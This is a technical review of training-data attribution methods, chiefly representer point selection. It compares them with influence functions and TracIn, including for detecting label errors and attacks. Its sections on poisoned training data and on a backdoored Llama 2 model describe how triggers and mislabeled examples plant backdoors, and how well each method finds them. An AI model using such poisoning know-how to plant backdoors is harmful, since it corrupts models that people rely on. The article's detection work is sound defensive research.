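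### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant wrong labels through a backdoor attack, adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and mislabeling them so that the trained model assigns the same wrong label to any image with the trigger. A defender who has a test image with the trigger can look for the training images responsible. This search also depends on the similarity between training and test images, so backdoor attacks test more of the method than random label errors do.

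K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, added a trigger to 100 MNIST images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1. Scores varied between training runs, so K and Søgaard averaged the scores over 20 models. The averaged representer values were higher for the poisoned images than for clean ones. In a similar test with handwritten letters, TracIn still picked out the poisoned images, but representer points and influence functions did not.

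*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) identified a likely reason for such failures. Poisoned examples share a pattern that is easy to learn, and each one helps the model fit the others. By the end of training, their loss can be close to zero, which makes their α close to zero too. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They also proved that for common losses with a single output, such as logistic loss, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient, so the problem also affects influence functions and TracIn.

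One experiment added 150 MNIST images of the digit 0, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random. Networks trained with them classified all new zeros as airplanes, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the standard methods consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training images. The zeros' losses were generally several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs. If a network assigns the label "airplane" a probability of 0.99 for an airplane photograph and 0.99999 for a training zero, the photograph's α is a thousand times as large. The zero then ranks higher only if the dot product of its features with those of the test image is more than a thousand times as large as the photograph's.

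Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, which they call renormalization, removes the size of the loss gradient. For representer points, they replace the derivative of the loss with its sign:

−(1/(2λn)) sign(∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) fᵢ · fₜ

where the derivative is for the class on the example's label. With softmax and cross-entropy this derivative is p − 1, which is always negative. Every training example therefore gets the same multiplier, and the ranking reduces to similarity in the last-layer features. The label no longer affects the score, and the scores no longer add up to the logit. (In a two-class model with a single output, the sign still depends on the label.) Ranking by α thus uses only the fit of each example, while the renormalized version uses only similarity.

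They then tested the methods on four published attacks. The table shows how well each method ranked the poisoned examples, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the poisoned share of the training set. The ranges cover the averages for different classes, triggers or target texts.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Representer points | Influence functions | TracIn | Renormalized TracIn |
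|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recordings | about 1% | 0.05–0.14 | 0.35–0.85 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Backdoor in images | 1.5% | 0.02–0.03 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.26–0.81 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Poisoned film reviews | 0.07% | 0.001–0.002 | 0.002–0.007 | 0.01–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Poisoned images with correct-looking labels | 0.2% | 0.02–0.03 | 0.07–0.15 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.85–0.96 |

The original representer points were the weakest of these methods on every attack. Renormalization improved both representer points and influence functions on all four attacks, generally by about a factor of ten. Representer points started with such low scores that a tenfold gain would still leave them well short of renormalized TracIn on most of the attacks. Renormalized TracIn, which compares gradients throughout training, achieved the near-perfect detection in the paper.

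Renormalization also cannot recover information that never reaches the last layer. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that some attacks are clearly visible in a network's final layer while others are visible only in its first, even when the architecture and dataset are the same.

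## Do the selected examples explain individual predictions?

Finding wrong labels is a different task from explaining why a network gave one photograph a high score for "horse". In 2018 Yeh and colleagues judged their explanations mostly by eye. They fine-tuned an image network, ResNet-50, on Animals with Attributes, refitted its last layer and looked at the training images with the largest representer values. For a photograph of three grizzly bears, the top excitatory images showed the same species and looked similar. For a photograph of a rhinoceros, the inhibitory images included elephants and zebras that resembled it. Yeh and colleagues considered none of the images selected by influence functions for the rhinoceros useful.

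### Antelopes mistaken for deer

In the paper's most detailed example, the network misclassified 15 of the 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12 ("almost all" in the figure caption), the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for "antelope". Each of the four shows antelopes but is labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant.

Yeh and colleagues concluded that such labels lead the network to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside a larger animal. They suggested removing the confusing images or letting the network predict several labels per image. The network also mistook one of the four training images for a deer, so they expected the same confusion elsewhere in the training set. They found that the network misclassified 8 of the 863 antelope training images, 6 of them as deer.

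The method led the researchers to four badly labelled photographs, but it is less clear that those photographs caused the 12 mistakes. They help explain the low score for "antelope", but the higher score for "deer" has its own list of contributions. The values also came from the refit, so the labels "zebra" and "elephant" affected them only through the original network's probabilities.

One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the explanation came from the person looking at the inhibitory image. The reviewer wanted a heatmap over each one, marking the feature that made it inhibitory, such as the unlabelled antelope. The published paper contains something similar. A sensitivity map shows how strongly a small change to each pixel of the test image x would change a logit. Since the logit is a sum over training examples, so is its map:

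∂zₜ/∂x = Σᵢ αᵢ ∂(fᵢ · fₜ)/∂x

For a test image of a zebra, the map for a training photograph that clearly showed a zebra's face was concentrated on the test zebra's face. The maps for other training photographs put more weight on the background. But all these maps mark regions of the test image, so a viewer would still have to spot the antelope next to the elephant in the training photograph.

Another reviewer proposed a test that doesn't rely on a person judging the examples by eye. It would sort the training examples by the absolute size of their representer values, remove the top 5%, then 10% and so on, retrain the model each time, and record when it first gets the test image wrong. The published paper doesn't include this test.

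### Why the lists change with λ but not with the test image

In 2021, Sui and colleagues examined the selected examples for a network that distinguished horses from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They refitted its last layer with λ set to 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1, and each time listed the top three training images for the same test image. The list for the smallest λ shared no images with the other three.

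The factor 1/(2λn) multiplies every α equally, so it cannot be the reason. After a refit, α is also proportional to the original probability minus the refitted one, and λ changes this gap by different amounts for different images. In a two-class model with one feature, the penalty shrinks every logit by the same percentage, which gives the following gaps.

| Original probability | Gap if logits shrink by 10% | Gap if logits shrink by 90% |
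|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.023 | 0.27 |

Under the weak penalty, the image the network was less sure of has 23 times the α of the other, but under the strong penalty it has the smaller α. Yeh and colleagues advise keeping λ small, but this does not fully solve the problem, since Sui and colleagues' list changed completely between λ = 0.00001 and λ = 0.0001. Incomplete optimization may have contributed to that change, because at λ = 0.00001 any leftover gradient is multiplied by 50,000.

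Sui and colleagues also found that different test images with the same predicted class received nearly the same list of training images. Four of them had the same top three in the same order. The same pattern appeared in text, where two favourable film reviews had the same top three training reviews. One test review was of an entertaining but historically unreliable film and the other was of a film about grace, yet one of the training reviews they shared discussed a zombie film.

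This also follows from the formula, because only fₜ in the representer value (αᵢfᵢ) · fₜ depends on the test image. Two test images whose feature vectors point in nearly the same direction will have nearly the same ranking of training examples. A large spread in α makes the problem worse. If a test image's dot products with the relevant training images all lie between 70 and 100, they can reverse the order set by α for two training images only if the larger α is less than 1.43 times the smaller.

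These lists weaken the antelope explanation. Four training images shared by 12 misclassified antelopes seem to reveal a common cause, but the same four may also top the inhibitory lists of the 166 antelopes the network classified correctly. Yeh and colleagues did not report whether they do. However, Sui and colleagues showed only a handful of lists from two-class problems, and the lists may vary more with the 50 classes of Animals with Attributes.

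### RPS-LJE

Sui and colleagues' remedy, RPS-LJE, drops the penalty and needs no refit. It works as follows:

1. Assume that the trained last-layer weights W are close to a stationary point of the ordinary training loss, so the average gradient there is about zero.
2. Take one small step that increases the loss, reaching nearby weights W′.
3. Approximate the gradient at W from the gradient and the Hessian H′ at W′, which gives 0 ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(W′) + H′(W − W′).
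4. Solve for the trained weights: W ≈ W′ − (1/n) Σᵢ H′⁻¹∇Lᵢ(W′).
5. Multiply by the test features, and divide the part that comes from W′ equally among the n training examples.

The result is

zₜ ≈ Σᵢ [ (1/n) W′fₜ − (1/n) (H′⁻¹∇Lᵢ(W′)) fₜ ]

The first term in the brackets is the same for every training example, so it cannot affect their order. The second is the negative of the change in the logit that a last-layer influence function predicts if example i is deleted, calculated at W′ instead of W. RPS-LJE therefore ranks examples from most excitatory to most inhibitory in the same order as an influence function on the logit would at slightly shifted weights.

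Sui and colleagues noticed the resemblance and described the remaining differences as subtle. For each of three test images, they showed the four most positive and four most negative training images under each method. RPS-LJE and influence functions had 22 of the 24 training images in common.

The three-example model from earlier shows the effect of the equal shares. Without a penalty, its weight is 1/3, so it predicts 0.667 for a test input with feature 2. We set the nearby weight to 0.3.

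| Training example | Equal share | Influence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| 2 (wrong label) | 0.2 | −0.867 | −0.667 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.667 |

The totals add up to the prediction, but the equal shares supply 0.6 of it and the influence terms only 0.067. As W′ approaches W, the sum of the influence terms approaches zero and the equal shares come to make up the whole logit. RPS-LJE keeps the sum that distinguished representer points from influence functions, but that sum shows almost nothing about how much each training example contributed to the prediction. Adding the equal shares can also change the signs and absolute sizes of the examples' values. Here the example with the wrong label has the largest influence term but no longer the largest total.

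RPS-LJE produced different lists for four test images of the same class. The top three images for one test image also stayed the same as the step size varied from 0.0005 to 0.01. That is a 20-fold range, however, while λ had varied 10,000-fold. Sui and colleagues also add damping, a setting much like λ, to the Hessian when the loss is not strictly convex in the last-layer weights. Cross-entropy loss with softmax is never strictly convex in these weights, because adding the same vector to every row of W leaves the probabilities unchanged.

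The derivation of RPS-LJE starts from a gradient near zero, although *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes the method as not assuming a stationary point. Sui and colleagues note that the near-zero assumption fails under early stopping, which ends training before the loss has settled.

### Deleting examples and retraining

In 2023, Tsai and colleagues ran a deletion test similar to the one the reviewer proposed. They trained small networks with three convolutional layers on four two-class problems: MNIST 1s and 5s, CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles, toxic and non-toxic comments, and AGnews stories about world affairs and sport. Each problem had 10,000 to 12,000 training examples.

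For each test input, they removed the examples that a method ranked as most harmful to the prediction, in steps of 2% of the data up to 10%. After each step they retrained the network and measured how much the prediction score rose, where a larger rise is better. The results are averaged over these steps, over 10 test inputs per network, and over 50 networks for images or 200 for text.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
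|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Last-layer features, α added up over training | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |

Representer points found examples whose removal mattered, at least for images. TracIn beat them on every dataset, by a factor of more than four on the toxic comments. Representer points and influence functions had similar results on text, but Tsai and colleagues computed influence functions there for only the last layer, because the networks had 1.6 million weights.

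The method in the bottom row of the table uses the same dot product of last-layer features as representer points, but its α sums the model's errors on the true labels throughout training. That change alone brought the AGnews score almost level with TracIn's, so much of the shortfall in these networks came from α rather than from the restriction to the last layer.

A comparison on the image datasets shows what was wrong with α. Tsai and colleagues varied only α, measuring similarity with gradients from the whole network each time. When α came from a refit to the model's own outputs, the scores were 1.88 on MNIST and 2.27 on CIFAR-10. They rose to 2.41 and 2.81 when α came from the final model's errors on the true labels, and to 3.52 and 3.26 when those errors were added up over training. Tsai and colleagues suggest that gradients carry less information once the loss has flattened out.

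These scores concern only inhibitory examples, and each deletion removed at least 200 of them, so they are weak evidence about the three or four images that a person would look at. Changes in class balance may also have helped every method. Inhibitory examples come mostly from the opposite class, and removing 1,200 of its 6,000 members would by itself raise the log-odds of the other class by about 0.2. Random deletion takes equally from both classes, so it does not control for this.

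### The last layer in text classifiers

A test with much smaller deletions gave a less favorable result. It appears in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) by Yeh, Taly and colleagues. Yeh had also led the original work on representer points. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify toxic comments and news stories. For each test text, they removed between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training examples and retrained the model 10 times for each deletion. Removing supporting examples should lower the score of the correct class, and removing opposing ones should raise it.

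| Ranking | Toxicity, supporting | Toxicity, opposing | AGnews, supporting | AGnews, opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | −0.008 | 0.021 | −0.016 | 0.028 |
| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0.033 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.021 | 0.028 |
| Word overlap times loss gradients | −0.067 | 0.063 | −0.090 | 0.072 |
| TracIn, word embeddings | −0.100 | 0.149 | −0.166 | 0.130 |

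All three last-layer methods barely moved the prediction, and even a measure based on shared words did better. The best method in the table applied TracIn to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the network's input. It adds up gradient products for the words that the training and test texts share. These gradients pass back through the whole network, so they reflect context as well as vocabulary. For example, the product for "not" was 0.34 between two sentences that both used it as a negation, but −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only".

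Yeh, Taly and colleagues blame what they call cancellation. By the last layer, examples have shared much of their processing, so their gradients overlap, and large positive and negative influences offset one another. In a small news classifier, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. The representer values in the three-example model nearly cancel in the same way.

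The 2022 and 2023 results differ on how much of the problem comes from using the last layer. TracIn failed on BERT's last layer even though it uses checkpoints from training, whereas Tsai and colleagues got good results from last-layer features once they changed α. The 2022 test used pretrained models and removed at most 0.2% of the data, while the 2023 test used small networks trained from scratch and removed up to 10%. Yeh, Taly and colleagues also limit their conclusion to models in which all layers are trained to produce a classification score. It may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned or when the model generates text.

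### Attribution for language models in 2025 and 2026

Most current work concerns models that generate text. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) lists three approaches: approximations of influence functions, direct comparisons of gradients, and rules from game theory for sharing credit. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, researchers also judge methods by how useful they are in practical tasks. *DATE-LM* (2025), for example, tests them on choosing training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. *DataDignity* (2026) further trains nine existing language models on invented articles, so that the source of an answer is known.

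A language model's raw hidden states, the closest counterpart to last-layer features, have predicted the effects of retraining poorly. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on many subsets of data and correlated each method's predictions with the actual losses. On a scale where 100 is perfect, similarity between last-layer hidden states averaged 3.9 over four datasets, compared with 10.0 for word overlap and 18.5 for LoGra, an efficient version of influence functions.

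Representations did much better once Sun and colleagues trained them for the purpose. They started with a small text encoder that scored 7.7 and trained it on the measured results of 10,000 fine-tuning runs, together with a new way of combining the scores of a group of examples. Their system, AirRep, scored 26.2 and processed examples nearly 100 times as fast as gradient methods.

Hidden states can also help when combined with gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) joins the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the start of the response, then compares the resulting vectors between training and test examples. Representer point selection uses similar quantities, but multiplies the features by the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. When harmful examples were hidden in the training data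 of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the joint method ranked them almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00, while the best of six gradient-based methods reached 0.59. For backdoor examples, the figures were 1.00 and 0.09. Planted examples resemble one another closely, which favours any measure of similarity, and finding them does not show that a method can predict the effect of removing them.

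The examples a user sees depend heavily on the choice of method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, internal states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. Rankings from methods of the same type agreed moderately, while those from different types agreed little.

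Direct deletion tests remain small. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make a generated passage more or less likely, and pick the training examples whose loss changes most. For four passages, they removed 20, 50 or 100 of the selected examples and retrained a small model from scratch. This raised the loss on the passages more than removing examples chosen by word overlap, text embeddings or another gradient method.

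None of the comparisons by Sun, Li, Schoenegger, Berdoz and their colleagues includes representer points. The 2018 theorem would apply to a language model's last layer, but every token of training text would count as a separate example and have one α for each token in the vocabulary. The model would also have to be refit. The closest evidence is still the 2022 experiments with BERT classifiers, which did not involve generating text.
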